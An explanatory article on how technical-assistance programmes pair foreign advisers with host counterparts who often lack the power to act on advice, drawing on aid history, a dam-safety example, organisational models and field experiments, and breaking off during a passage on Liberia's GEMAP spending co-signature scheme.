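# Technical advice to counterparts who cannot act on it: how advisory programmes are designed and what they achieve

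## What an advisory relationship is and why the counterpart often lacks power

Technical assistance is help in the form of expertise, training and advice instead of money or goods. Governments have provided it as foreign aid since the late 1940s, and aid statistics usually call it technical cooperation. Armed forces, nuclear regulators and, more recently, AI safety organisations have their own versions. Usually an outside specialist works alongside a counterpart in the receiving organisation, explains what ought to change, and relies on the counterpart to make the change. Often the counterpart agrees but cannot do it, because someone else holds the authority, the budget or the means of enforcement.

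### The roles

In a hypothetical example, a rich country's dam-safety agency sends an engineer to advise the dam inspectorate of a poorer country. The engineer's counterpart is the chief inspector. After some weeks of measurement, both conclude that one old dam is unsafe when its reservoir is full and that the water should be lowered four metres before the rains. The chief inspector writes an order to lower it. But the law lets the energy minister overrule the inspectorate, and because the capital needs the electricity, the minister leaves the water level unchanged.

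The agency is the provider, meaning the state, organisation or company that supplies the expertise, and the country that receives the engineer is the host. The engineer is the adviser, who can recommend and explain but cannot give orders in the host. The inspector is the counterpart, the person or unit with whom the adviser works. The minister is the decision-maker, who can order, fund or block the change. There may be several decision-makers. If the dam also needs a new spillway, for example, the finance ministry has to provide the money. Sometimes the counterpart is also the decision-maker, which makes the adviser's job much simpler.

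The problem is different when the counterpart has power but disagrees with the advice. Suppose the inspector's order were final, but the inspector thought the engineer's flood estimate too gloomy and refused to sign. The engineer would then need better evidence or a better argument. The UK International Development Committee's *Future of UK aid and development assistance* (2026), a transcript of evidence to MPs, records a discussion of a real disagreement of this kind. The committee's chair, Sarah Champion, asked how British expertise would change anything where a government has no regard for girls' education. Jenny Chapman, the development minister, answered that Britain could argue that failing to educate half the population harms the economy. Chapman added that in places such as Pakistan, Britain also helps civil society groups learn to lobby their own government.

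Or suppose the inspector had the power and the will to act, but nobody in the inspectorate could calculate the size of a flood. Then the counterpart lacks skill, and training may be enough.

Neither remedy would lower the reservoir in the original story, because the inspector needs no persuading and a course in hydrology would not give the inspector the power to lower it. Whaites (2025), in *Understanding and Using Smart Technical Assistance*, a guide for Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), gives an example from tax policy. A technocrat in a finance ministry may know which reforms the country needs, and an adviser may help to set them out, but "powerful blockers elsewhere" can still stifle the change. Real counterparts often lack both skill and power, so a provider has to test for each.

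### Why providers end up with counterparts who cannot act

Chapman told the International Development Committee that "nerd-to-nerd diplomacy" seems to work, because people in a field such as health would sooner listen to a fellow professional than to a foreign-ministry adviser. Shared expertise gives a provider access to the laboratory, the tax office or the inspectorate, but it is much less help in reaching the minister, who is seldom a specialist and has other things to consider.

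Requests for help can also lead advisers to counterparts who lack power. Many requests come from counterparts themselves, and Whaites notes that some of these counterparts are frustrated reformers who want people able to deliver. Almost by definition, their own position has not been enough to achieve the reforms they want.

Providers also seek such people out. *How to Do Technical Assistance (Well)*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies aid, advises finding and supporting capable mid-level leaders, since even badly run states have pockets that work. These leaders will probably make the best use of an adviser's time, but they answer to superiors, and how much that matters depends on the subject. The same post describes the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which helps governments write and enforce limits on lead in paint. Those limits face little political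 opposition, so an official of modest rank may get quite far with them. The same official would probably get less far with a proposal to lower a reservoir that supplies the capital.

Sovereignty also limits an adviser's authority. The United Nations wrote rules for technical assistance in 1948. *Knowledge, innovation and re-inventing technical assistance for development* (Wilson, 2006) describes them, drawing on the account of David Owen, the UN official in charge of the early programme. Help was to go only to and through governments, as far as possible in the form the country wanted, and was never to serve as a means of political interference. Keenleyside, another UN official, wrote in 1952 that an expert must avoid "any assumption of authority". The rules protect a host from foreigners who would take over its ministries, which countries just out of colonial rule feared. They also mean that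 an adviser has only as much influence as the host's officials allow, and would break the rules by trying to overrule a minister.

Counterparts also often lack power because help goes to the weakest institutions, where even the head of a unit may have no budget, no staff and no means of enforcing a decision. Keenleyside saw the administrative weakness of many receiving governments as an "exceedingly difficult situation". Four decades later the World Bank similarly held that borrowers are least able to absorb technical assistance when they need it most, according to *Technical Cooperation in Transition*, a review for the Norwegian foreign ministry (Grevstad and Hauglin, 1994).

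This pattern holds only loosely. Grevstad and Hauglin also report little connection between how much technical cooperation a country received and how much it needed. A country's colonial past mattered a good deal. More recently, the Center for Global Development's *Rethinking Technical Assistance* reported on a survey of more than 900 officials in the Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria in 2019 and 2020. Departments for infrastructure and the economic sectors were the most likely to receive technical assistance, at 91 per cent, and these are not obviously the weakest parts of a state. Ease of access and the limits of sovereignty probably explain more of the problem than weakness does, since both also apply to strong hosts.

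### The expert and the understudy

The arrangement is about as old as the United Nations. At its first session, in 1946, the General Assembly asked for a study of ways to provide expert advice to members that wanted it. By December 1948 the UN had a programme with four parts: missions of international experts, fellowships abroad, experts who would train local technicians, and the spread of technical information. The programme was tiny, spending $300,000 in 1949, its first full year, according to the figures from Owen that Wilson cites.

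That January, US President Harry Truman made technical assistance the fourth point of his inaugural address. The Truman Library's *The Challenge of International Aid* quotes his promise of a "bold new program" to share scientific and industrial progress with "underdeveloped areas". The General Assembly approved an expanded UN programme later that year, and Owen expected the budget to rise to between $20 million and $25 million. The expanded programme had 1,500 projects in 130 countries by 1965, when the UN merged it with a smaller fund to create the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

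Everyone involved thought the problem was a shortage of trained people. Newly independent states had few engineers, administrators or managers, so foreign experts would do the work while schools and scholarships produced their successors. To speed up the handover, providers paired each expert with a local "counterpart", a word that at first meant something close to an understudy. The counterpart would learn on the job and take sole charge of the position when the expert went home, and the number of experts would gradually fall to zero.

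Whether the understudy gained any power depended on the expert's role. Some experts held line posts, which are positions in the host's own hierarchy that carry duties and powers, and their successors stood to inherit those powers. An expert who only gave advice had no such powers to pass on, so a counterpart could learn everything the expert knew and still have no more authority to make decisions.

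Foreign experts remained numerous, especially in Africa. In 1963 nearly half of the world's roughly 44,000 technical assistance staff, excluding teachers, were working in sub-Saharan Africa. By 1970 the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, had 42,500 staff there, including teachers. Grevstad and Hauglin state flatly that the strategy failed, above all in Africa, where most countries still depended on foreigners for core functions of public administration in the 1990s.

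Evaluators were usually satisfied when an expert's task was to get a road built, but usually not when it was to strengthen an institution so that local staff could take over. A construction team can finish a road without anyone else in the ministry changing how they work, while strengthening an institution requires the agreement of people the expert may never meet.

Complaints were already common by the late 1960s, but Wilson points out that critics in that decade still assumed knowledge flowed from countries that had it to countries that lacked it, and argued about how to improve the flow. Criticism grew harsher in the 1980s. UNDP and the World Bank jointly concluded in 1986 that technical cooperation had not brought Africa the results they expected, and in 1991 a World Bank task force wrote of "poor performance" in the Bank's own management of it.

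*Rethinking technical cooperation* (1993), which Elliot Berg edited for UNDP, brought the criticism together. As Grevstad and Hauglin summarise the book, Berg traced the failures to the relationship between donor and recipient, and judged the pairing of expert and counterpart unsuitable for building a host's capacity. Many so-called advisers were gap-filling, or doing the host's work themselves, and Berg wanted providers to admit it. Where a host needed an outsider to do a job, Berg thought the outsider should hold a full line post, with a schedule for replacement and a training programme for the successor. Elsewhere Berg preferred short coaching visits, local consultants, and twinning, in which an institution works with a similar one abroad.

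Berg also observed that technical assistance usually came free and as a package, so a host had to accept all of it or none and could not choose its experts by quality or price. Officials came to treat the experts as an extra that they had neither asked nor paid for. Many of the local staff who were supposed to learn from the experts were badly paid, and left for other jobs or ran businesses on the side. Berg proposed handing control of the assistance to hosts gradually. Donors were reluctant because they feared corruption and doubted hosts' ability to manage the programmes, but hosts had little reason to commit to ones that somebody else controlled.

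*Southern perspectives on technical cooperation* (Scott, 2009) reviewed what people in receiving countries had written about technical cooperation and found a general perception that government leadership of these programmes was more theoretical than practical. Consultants tended to answer more to the donor who paid them than to the ministry where they worked.

Berg's critique explains only part of the dam story, because it concerns whether the donor or the host controls the assistance. A host could choose and pay all its own advisers and still have a minister who overrules the inspector. Whaites helps explain the rest. Organisations also fail through poor leadership, weak accountability and bad systems, which one member of staff or a small group cannot fix, so champions of reform struggle to make progress inside their own institution. The old model treated a skill as something an expert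 could leave behind in one person.

### How much of it there is

Spending on technical assistance is large, but nobody knows exactly how large. OECD members spent $12.8 billion on it in 1992, which was 21 per cent of their official development assistance, the standard measure of government aid. That figure left out advice bundled with investment projects, advice that hosts paid for with loans, and the work of charities. A broader World Bank estimate from the same period was about $20 billion a year. More recently, the Center for Global Development put the share at an average of 13 per cent of total aid between 2018 and 2022. The two percentages may be based on different definitions, so the decline is approximate. Even so, in the Center's survey of four African countries, 85 per cent of government units received technical assistance, alone or with funding.

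Since then, aid as a whole has shrunk faster than ever before. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid from its main donor group fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion. Bilateral spending on development programmes, projects and technical cooperation, which the OECD reports as one figure, fell by 26.3 per cent. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts a further drop of 6.9 per cent in 2026, on a slightly different measure. Donors may therefore be talking more about expertise while spending less on it.

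Britain has gone furthest in making this change a policy. In May 2025 The Independent reported that Chapman would tell MPs of plans to share British expertise instead of providing money, and the government now lists "from grants to expertise" among four shifts in its aid. It plans eight "Communities of Expertise", groups of UK-based specialists who will support partner countries. British aid will meanwhile fall by 42 per cent between 2023 and 2027–28, according to *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026), a report by the official aid watchdog, ICAI. The yearly allocation for each of eleven long-standing partners, including Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Malawi, will shrink to £5 million by 2028–29. This amount appears to be the FCDO's estimate of the cost of running a partnership based on expertise and investment.

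MPs on the International Development Committee were not convinced by the turn to expertise. Their report, *UK Aid and Development Assistance in a Fracturing World* (2026), says it may be the hardest of the four shifts to get right and asks the government to produce its evidence. The Center for Global Development post describes the offer more bluntly as some advice but no more money.

When an adviser's counterpart lacks power, losing the grant money means losing something that could interest a finance minister who has no time for a technical report. Chapman told the International Development Committee that Britain's bilateral programmes had long ago stopped being large enough to make a country do something, and that its influence now rests much more on diplomacy and political connections. Few inspectorates will have much diplomatic influence or many political connections.

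## Finding out who can act before advice is offered

A provider can often learn whether a counterpart has the power to use the advice before the technical work begins. The method is to break the recommendation into separate decisions and ask, for each one, who may take it, who can block it, who pays and who loses. For the dam in the earlier example, the list might look like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | Who can block it | Who pays | Who loses |
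|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the water four metres before the rains | Chief inspector | Energy minister | The power company, in lost sales | Electricity users in the capital, and the minister if they blame the government |
| Build a larger spillway | Energy minister | Finance ministry | The treasury | Other projects that need the same money |
| Measure seepage through the dam every week | Chief inspector | The dam's operator, by refusing entry | The inspectorate | Almost nobody |

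The inspector has the authority to sign the order to lower the water, so a provider that asked only who may decide would think the inspector was the right counterpart. The next column shows why that would be a mistake. The last column helps to predict whether anyone will use a veto, because people with nothing to lose seldom do. A finance ministry that dislikes the spillway can also block it quietly by not answering letters about it.

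Laws and organisation charts show who has the formal right to decide, but filling in the rest of the list requires interviews and a look at past cases. Whaites recommends talking to people at every level and process mapping, which means following a piece of work through an organisation to see how staff really do it and where it gets stuck. If a ministry has a plan for girls' education, for example, the provider should find out how the ministry produced it, whether anyone has costed it and who is championing it. An adviser to the dam inspectorate could trace its last few orders to lower a reservoir and see how many the operators obeyed. A good time to propose this kind of study is when the host asks for help, since it already wants something from the provider.

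### Authority, acceptance and ability

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) offers a simpler test, based on three things a reform needs. Authority is the legal, political, organisational or personal support required to make the change. Acceptance is how far the people affected agree that the change is needed and can live with the consequences. Ability is the time, money and skills to start. The book calls the overlap of the three the "change space".

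A team using the test rates authority, acceptance and ability as low, medium or large. For authority, it names the people who could approve the work and notes which would probably support it now. For acceptance, it scores every interested person or organisation from 1 to 10 on likely support and again on influence, then calculates the proportion that score above 5 on both. For ability, it identifies the smallest group that would have to do the work and estimates how much of their time it would take. The team writes down the assumptions behind its ratings, since many are guesses about how other people will behave, and corrects them as it learns more.

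The dam inspector has plenty of ability and a fair amount of acceptance, at least among engineers, but very little authority. The change needs all three at once, so ability and acceptance cannot make up for the lack of authority.

Andrews and colleagues apply the test separately to each cause of a problem. They find the causes by repeatedly asking why, a technique borrowed from Toyota. In their hypothetical example, set in Malawi, money for public services goes missing. One reason is that the budget comes late, which delays the decision to buy, so officials rush their purchases and pay inflated prices. Another is that officials divert money to local people, who are poor and expect them to share it. Andrews and colleagues suppose that a reformer could start on purchasing straight away but would have to build support before addressing the diversion of money.

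The book also describes a country it calls Mantia, where officials wanted more jobs in one part of the economy. They had planned to improve the regulations that the World Bank's Doing Business indicators measured. Instead they asked firms why they employed so few people, and identified 42 problems, few of which concerned those regulations. For each problem, the officials listed who would have to act, whether those people had the authority, whether they were likely to accept the task, and whether a suitable policy already existed. Earlier policies had already dealt with some problems. Others were ready for quick action, and the rest needed work on authority and acceptance first.

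The paper presents this as a heuristic, not a scientific measure. The accuracy of the ratings depends on what the raters know, and a frustrated reformer may well overrate the support higher up.

### Institutions that only look right

Andrews and colleagues also warn about isomorphic mimicry, in which reforms copy the look of a working institution without its function. A government passes a model law or opens an anti-corruption bureau because well-run governments have them. Internal audit developed mostly in English-speaking countries and took its modern form only in 1979, but it is now standard in projects to strengthen governments everywhere. An audit unit can have an office, trained staff and a good manual even if no minister ever changes course because of its findings.

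Schooling is the book's clearest example. Many countries went from having almost no public schools to having "a building called a school, occupied by a person called a teacher". The book treats this as a huge gain, but criticises governments and donors for then counting enrolment as education when the harder job of getting children to learn had barely begun.

Imitation is especially tempting when the counterpart lacks power. A unit head who cannot order a reservoir lowered can still write a dam-safety strategy, set up a committee and send staff on courses. The provider will probably welcome these because it needs something to report. A diagnosis should therefore look for decisions that went against powerful interests. If a dam inspectorate has modern regulations but has never made a power company lose a day's generation, it probably has little power in practice, unless its dams have been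 unusually free of problems.

### What it is worth to inform a counterpart

A counterpart without the formal right to decide may still influence the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A well-informed subordinate can have real authority without formal authority, because a superior who knows little about a subject will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes for fear of choosing something worse.

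In their model, a superior and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects, some of them bad. The superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project the superior likes best, which is worth B. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior approves the subordinate's favourite, which is worth on average a share α of B to the superior. The closer their interests, the higher α is. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of becoming informed, the superior's expected payoff is:

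E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose α is 0.6 and an adviser's teaching raises e from 0.3 to 0.8. If the superior seldom knows the subject (E = 0.2), the payoff rises from 0.344B to 0.584B, a gain of 0.24B. If the superior usually knows it (E = 0.9), the payoff rises from 0.918B to 0.948B, a gain of 0.03B, one-eighth as large.

These gains go to the superior, but a provider may care more about how often the counterpart's own proposal is adopted. The probability of that is (1 − E)·e, which rises from 24 to 64 per cent with the uninformed superior and from 3 to 8 per cent with the informed one.

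The superior's knowledge also affects how hard the subordinate tries. In the model, subordinates put effort into learning until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected reward, (1 − E)·b, where b is what they gain from getting their own favourite project. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.9 also cuts that reward to an eighth of what it was. An inspector who expects the minister to decide regardless has little reason to study hydrology.

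According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates have more real authority when their superior is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before overruling them. So a counterpart's power can vary from one decision to the next. The dam inspector may effectively control a hundred small reservoirs that the minister never thinks about, but have no say over the one that supplies the capital.

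The model leaves out money and enforcement, and treats a counterpart's lack of influence as a matter of who knows what. A rougher calculation can include the other obstacles. The probabilities here are invented. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the advice is right, 0.9 that the counterpart understands it, 0.7 that the counterpart wants to follow it, 0.1 that the decision-maker permits it and 0.6 that someone funds it. The chance that all five happen is:

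0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.03

That is about 3 per cent. If the adviser explains everything so well that understanding becomes certain, the total rises to 3.4 per cent. If the adviser instead raises the chance of permission from 0.1 to 0.4, it rises to 12 per cent. The second improvement is 27 times as large, so it would be better value even at 20 times the cost.

Multiplying like this assumes that every step is necessary and that each number is the chance of a step succeeding once the earlier ones have. Comparing the two improvements also assumes that changing one number does not affect the others, which is often untrue. For example, an inspector may want the change more after hearing that the minister might allow it. The calculation also leaves out partial success, such as a minister agreeing to lower the water by two metres instead of four. It is more useful for deciding where to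 put effort than for forecasting outcomes.

### Mayors, city departments and police stations

Three field experiments involved people with very different amounts of power. The experiments also differ in country, policy and method, and none randomly assigned power, so comparing them is only suggestive.

Brazilian mayors are about as powerful as a counterpart can be. Voters elect them directly, and they have considerable legal power over local policy, including the enforcement of municipal taxes. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors, all from municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people, and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 per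 cent came.

Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. In the control group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said their municipality used reminders. A mayor's attendance raised this figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20 points. Tax officials in the invited mayors' municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so the mayors had probably passed the information on to them.

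Hjort and colleagues chose a cheap, easy and uncontroversial policy, and they acknowledge that leaders might be slower to act on evidence for one that is expensive or politically sensitive. Still, some of the mayors apparently used advice that took only 45 minutes to give.

City departments in the United States had less freedom. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) follows up 73 trials in 30 cities. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, ran the trials with the cities. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message, such as one asking people to pay overdue fines. The cities had good reason to use the results, because their own staff had helped design the messages, the evidence came from their own residents, and officials had settled any legal or political objections before the trial started.

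Yet the cities later used a tested message in only 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. The adoption rate was 30 per cent when the result was positive and statistically significant, and 25 per cent when the message had no effect or a negative one. Whether the city had already been sending something similar mattered far more. The adoption rate was 67 per cent (14 of 21 trials) when it had, and 12 per cent (6 of 52) when the message was new. The cities that did not adopt a new message stopped sending anything.

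DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A department that sends a letter every year can easily change the wording, but a new letter needs someone to make it part of the routine. Paper and postage costs do not seem to be the reason, because the gap was about the same for online messages. When the researchers asked city officials what would most help them adopt a successful message, they ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. That suggests a lack of authority as well as inertia, since the staff who ran the trials could test a message but could not always get their managers to keep using it.

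DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had more influence in places that already sent letters. Even a mayor may find it easier to adjust an existing routine than to start a new one, but the estimate is imprecise and other explanations also fit the data.

In Rajasthan, India, the head of the state police asked for help in 2005 and senior officers chose four reforms to test, but the obstacle was further down the ranks. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that assigned these reforms at random among 162 police stations. Three of the reforms reduced the freedom of station chiefs. One froze staff transfers. Another gave constables a weekly day off and rotated their duties, so chiefs could no longer hand out leave and easy jobs to favourites. The third put civilian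 observers in the stations.

The stations complied on paper but much less in practice, which is isomorphic mimicry on the scale of a single police station. Of those assigned to the day-off scheme, 84 per cent reported having one. The researchers also sent surveyors to ask constables privately when they had last had a day off. The scheme made a difference at first, with an average of about 21 days since the last day off, against 29 in other stations. By the fifth round of visits, the figures were 32 and 30. Observers were present only about 10 per cent of the time they were meant to be, although the books they were supposed to sign were usually full.

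The transfer freeze did better, probably because transfers need approval from headquarters. Over the project, stations under the freeze lost 21 per cent of their staff, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. But none of the three reforms measurably changed how the police treated people who came to report a crime.

Two other measures bypassed the station chiefs. Headquarters could order individual officers to attend training, and 88 per cent of those selected did. The training made them somewhat more polite to the public. The researchers also sent people to report invented crimes and told the police afterwards that the visit had been a test. At the first visits, control stations agreed to register 48 per cent of the complaints. After five visits, the estimated rate was close to 75 per cent, even though the researchers had promised not to pass the results to anyone's superiors.

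Banerjee and colleagues think the chiefs had good reason to undermine reforms that weakened them. The chiefs may also have learned that nobody would punish them for ignoring the rules, and five measures are too few to be sure. However, a follow-up experiment supports Banerjee and colleagues' view. When they offered officers better postings for good work at drink-driving checkpoints, without relying on middle managers, performance improved greatly.

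A provider should therefore also ask who has to carry out each decision. In Rajasthan the police chief had the authority to order the reforms and was enthusiastic about them, but station chiefs could still defeat them by doing very little to carry them out.

### Choosing a response

A provider that knows who can act has five broad options. The simplest is to advise only on what the counterpart controls. Limits on lead in paint suit this approach because hardly anyone opposes them. The Center for Global Development notes that there is also little demand for them, because people cannot see the problem, so an adviser's main task is to get a regulator's attention. The American trials suggest that advice is also more likely to be acted on if it alters something the counterpart already does. At the dam, that might mean adding seepage measurements to the inspectors' regular visits. The drawback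 is that the things a counterpart controls may not matter much, as with weekly seepage measurements, which would not lower the water level.

The provider can also help the counterpart gain powers, including by obtaining posts that carry them. Parliament might abolish the minister's right to overrule the inspectorate. A milder version would let the inspector's order take effect at once unless the minister publicly cancelled it. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The superior can still step in, but doing so has enough drawbacks that it will happen only when the stakes are high. Aghion and Tirole also expect superiors to give up decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the subordinate. The inspector could probably win the final say over farm reservoirs much sooner than over the capital's power supply.

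If the counterpart's powers cannot grow in time, the adviser can try to reach the decision-maker. The Brazilian experiment shows that this can work when the leader lacks only information. It will not help with a minister who understands the flood risk and still prefers the electricity, because changing that decision would take pressure. Going to a superior can also cause trouble with the counterpart. In Aghion and Tirole's model, when interests differ enough, subordinates do better by keeping their superiors uninformed, because an informed superior is more likely to overrule them. An inspector who has been quietly managing the small reservoirs may not want the minister to take an interest in dams. The adviser should find out whether the counterpart objects before asking for a meeting with the minister.

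Some decision-makers who will not act now might do so after an election or a bad flood. Meanwhile, the adviser and counterpart can draft the order, work out the cost of replacement electricity and win over people whose support they will need. Andrews and colleagues describe something similar in Sweden's budget reforms of the 1990s. A small group of technical experts began with a new budget calendar and ways to cut spending, because they already had political support for these and could build on earlier trials. More far-reaching changes, including laws that moved budget responsibilities from parliament to the finance ministry, came five to ten years after the start. The Swedes had not used the authority, acceptance and ability test, which Andrews and colleagues applied afterwards. Few advisers stay for ten years, so such preparation depends on the counterpart continuing the work.

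Finally, the provider can decline, though a low chance of success is not enough reason by itself. If lowering the reservoir would avoid $50 million in damage, a 3 per cent chance of achieving it is worth $1.5 million, far more than one engineer costs for a season. Declining makes sense if the same engineer could do more good in a country where the inspector's orders stand. It also makes sense if the adviser's presence would do harm, for example if the minister could answer concerns about the dam by saying that a foreign expert was already looking at it.

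## Setting the adviser's role and powers

A provider that decides to go ahead has to settle what powers its adviser will have. At one extreme is an expert who visits for two weeks and writes a report. At the other is a foreign controller without whose signature a ministry cannot spend money. These are the main roles, in rough order of power:

| Role | Who gives the adviser orders | What the adviser may refuse | What the host gives up | How the role tends to fail |
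|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting expert | The provider | Any instruction from the host | A little staff time and some information | Nobody uses the report |
| Resident adviser | The provider, though the host sets much of the agenda | Work outside the contract | An office, regular meetings and some privacy | The adviser starts doing the staff's work |
| Adviser embedded in a team | The head of the team, day to day | Work outside the job description | The team's privacy | The adviser loses independence, or colleagues suspect a spy |
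| Institutional twinning | Each institution directs its own staff | Work outside the joint plan | Staff time, and some freedom to look elsewhere for a model | The host copies rules that it cannot enforce |
| Line post | The host | Tasks that conflict with the contract | A post that one of its own people could hold | Nobody is ready to take over |
| Co-signatory | The provider, under an agreement with the host | Consent to spending or appointments | Sole control of those decisions | Officials go round the signature, or wait for it to end |

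Giving an adviser more power over the work does not always bring more independence. A visiting engineer can tell the energy minister that the dam is dangerous without fear of dismissal, but cannot order the water lowered. A foreigner serving as chief inspector could sign that order, but would work for the government and would have to accept the minister's decision to overrule it. Appointing the engineer as chief inspector would therefore not help, because the post does not include the power to override the minister.

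A co-signatory is independent and powerful, but only has the power to refuse. This can prevent harmful actions, such as paying a false invoice. At the dam, the harm comes from leaving the reservoir full, so a veto would help only if the rules required a new signature every month to keep it that way.

### Roles without formal power

The United Nations' *Technical Co-operation Personnel and OPAS Officers* (1982), a staff instruction that remained in force until 2010, barred visiting experts from taking orders from any government, including the one they were advising. It also normally limited them to six months' work in any twelve. Such experts are free to give unwelcome advice, but they have often left by the time the finance ministry has questions about it.

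A resident adviser remains available to answer questions. Sunshine (1995), in *Managing Technical Assistance*, describes holding such a post from 1991 to 1993 with the committee that licensed foreign investment in Laos. The minister responsible met Sunshine alone every week or two to hear about the work, criticise it and ask for confidential advice. These meetings gave Sunshine some influence over decisions but no formal power to make them.

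It was less clear whom Sunshine's team worked for. UNDP sponsored the project, but the World Bank managed the first contract and wanted to approve the team's reports and important messages before UNDP or the Lao government saw them. The team worked inside the Lao committee, far from the Bank's headquarters, and both UNDP and the committee wanted to see findings sooner. The conflict ended only when UNDP replaced the Bank as manager for the second phase.

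An embedded adviser joins one of the host's own teams and shares its tasks. *Joint Evaluation Study of Provision of Technical Assistance Personnel* (Land, 2007) drew on more than 200 interviews, mostly about advisers in Mozambique, Vietnam and the Solomon Islands. In Mozambique, advisers who worked outside a host institution had fewer chances to influence it, while those inside risked losing their impartiality or seeming to meddle in its internal affairs. One group of embedded advisers there worked on public-sector reform without a fixed list of outputs. They produced less than expected in the short term, but Land credits their approach with building support for longer-term change.

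Providers can make an embedded adviser's position harder by expecting the adviser both to develop the host's staff and to supervise its use of money. Danida's *Synthesis of Evaluations on Technical Assistance* (2007), a review for the Danish aid agency, found that agencies used advisers as "extended arms" to gather information and control funds, often without putting this in the job description. Belgian Technical Cooperation's *Changing minds and attitudes* (2006) describes the same conflict between the two roles. An official who thinks the adviser reports to the donor will probably hide mistakes that the adviser could help fix. SNV, a Dutch development organisation, avoided the conflict by providing advisers who did not manage project funds.

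Twinning is a partnership between institutions. The European Union has run a twinning programme since 1998, originally to help countries in central and eastern Europe prepare for membership. A ministry or regulator in a member state sends civil servants, including a resident twinning adviser, to a similar body in the host country, and both institutions commit to specific results. The dam inspectorate would have access to people of different ranks, including the head of the visiting agency, who could probably get a meeting with the energy minister more easily than a lone engineer could. The risk is isomorphic mimicry, in which the host adopts its partner's regulations without gaining the power to enforce them.

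### Foreigners in line posts

In 1956 the UN began planning to supply newly independent countries with administrators as well as advisers. The scheme, which became known as OPEX (operational and executive personnel), put foreigners into line posts from the late 1950s.

The UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1963) with the UN set the terms on which OPEX officers worked in British overseas territories. Officers took orders only from the territory's government and needed its approval to report to the UN. They could refuse tasks that conflicted with the UN's purposes or with their international status. The territory paid them the same salary as a local official of their rank, and the UN added a stipend and allowances. The territory accepted liability for their mistakes, except for wilful neglect or reckless misconduct.

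These terms avoided some of the problems Berg later described, because the host directed the officer and paid part of the cost. They did less to ensure that anyone would take over from the officer. Officers had to help train local staff, but only as far as the host's government approved, and the agreement did not require the government to name a successor.

OPEX never became large. Muschik (2018), in *Managing the world*, a history of the scheme, notes that in 1963 UN staff were still struggling with its appointments' reputation as "second-class". The scheme was also awkward to run, because each officer had a contract with the UN as well as a relationship with the host. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *OPAS/OPEX arrangements*, UN agencies agreed in 1964 that the arrangements were too complex and asked for a study, which was still not available in 1970. Muschik nevertheless argues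 that the scheme had a lasting effect on aid, shifting it from advising hosts towards doing the work for them.

The ODI Fellowship applies a similar idea to people at the start of their careers. ODI, a British think tank, sends postgraduate economists and statisticians abroad for two years to work as local civil servants. The first three fellows began in 1963, and more than 1,300 have followed, according to ODI Global's *ODI Fellowship Scheme 2026* (2026), a recruitment notice. The scheme aims to fill gaps in governments' staff and to give the fellows experience.

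Ecorys, a consultancy, evaluated the fellowship in *Supporting civil service improvements in low and middle income countries* (2021) and found confusion about what fellows should do once they arrived. Some people expected them to fill a gap by collecting data, preparing budgets and writing papers, while others expected them to build their colleagues' abilities through training and better systems. After more than fifty years, the scheme was still somewhat vague about what capacity building meant. Ecorys also recommended that the scheme manage fellows more actively and put more resources into posts where they could do well.

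Host governments keep asking for fellows, so they presumably find them useful. In ODI (2023), a promotional booklet, the head of Nigeria's statistics bureau, Yemi Kale, praised fellows for improving the quality and quantity of the bureau's output. But continuing demand does not show that fellows have much lasting effect on the ministries, since it could equally mean that the same gaps return whenever fellows leave.

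### Advisers and officers together in the Solomon Islands

The Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) used advisers alongside line officers, who held government posts themselves. The Australian-led mission arrived in 2003, after several years of violence had left the government barely working. Foreigners took over some of the state's most powerful financial posts, including accountant general and deputy commissioner of inland revenue. Others served as magistrates, public prosecutors and government lawyers.

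RAMSI also had advisory posts, but the distinction between these and line posts often disappeared in practice. Land found that the public service had so many vacancies that advisers did much of the routine work as well. Solomon Islands officials liked that foreigners in line posts answered directly to superiors in the host government. With advisers from donor projects, it was often less clear who was in charge.

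Land thought technical assistance could help to restore stability, which would make longer-term improvements possible. But the work depended heavily on foreigners, and the government was unlikely to recruit and keep qualified replacements. Four years into the mission, RAMSI had only begun to define what it meant by capacity and how its staff should develop it. By then many of those staff had been running parts of the government for some time.

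The mission ended in 2017. When riots broke out in the capital in 2021, the government asked Australia to send police again. That request is some evidence of how secure the peace was, but it reveals little about whether the tax office or the treasury kept the improvements foreign officers had made.

### A second signature in Liberia

Liberia went further by giving foreigners a veto over spending. Its civil war ended in 2003, and audits in 2005 found widespread corruption, including under the transitional government. Donors proposed the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program, or GEMAP, which would place international experts in ministries and state-owned companies and require their signatures on payments. The US Institute of Peace paper *Is Liberia's Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program a "Necessary Intrusion?"* describes months of difficult negotiations over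 sovereignty before the government signed in September 2005. According to the United Nations, the government agreed only after realising that donors might stop all aid.

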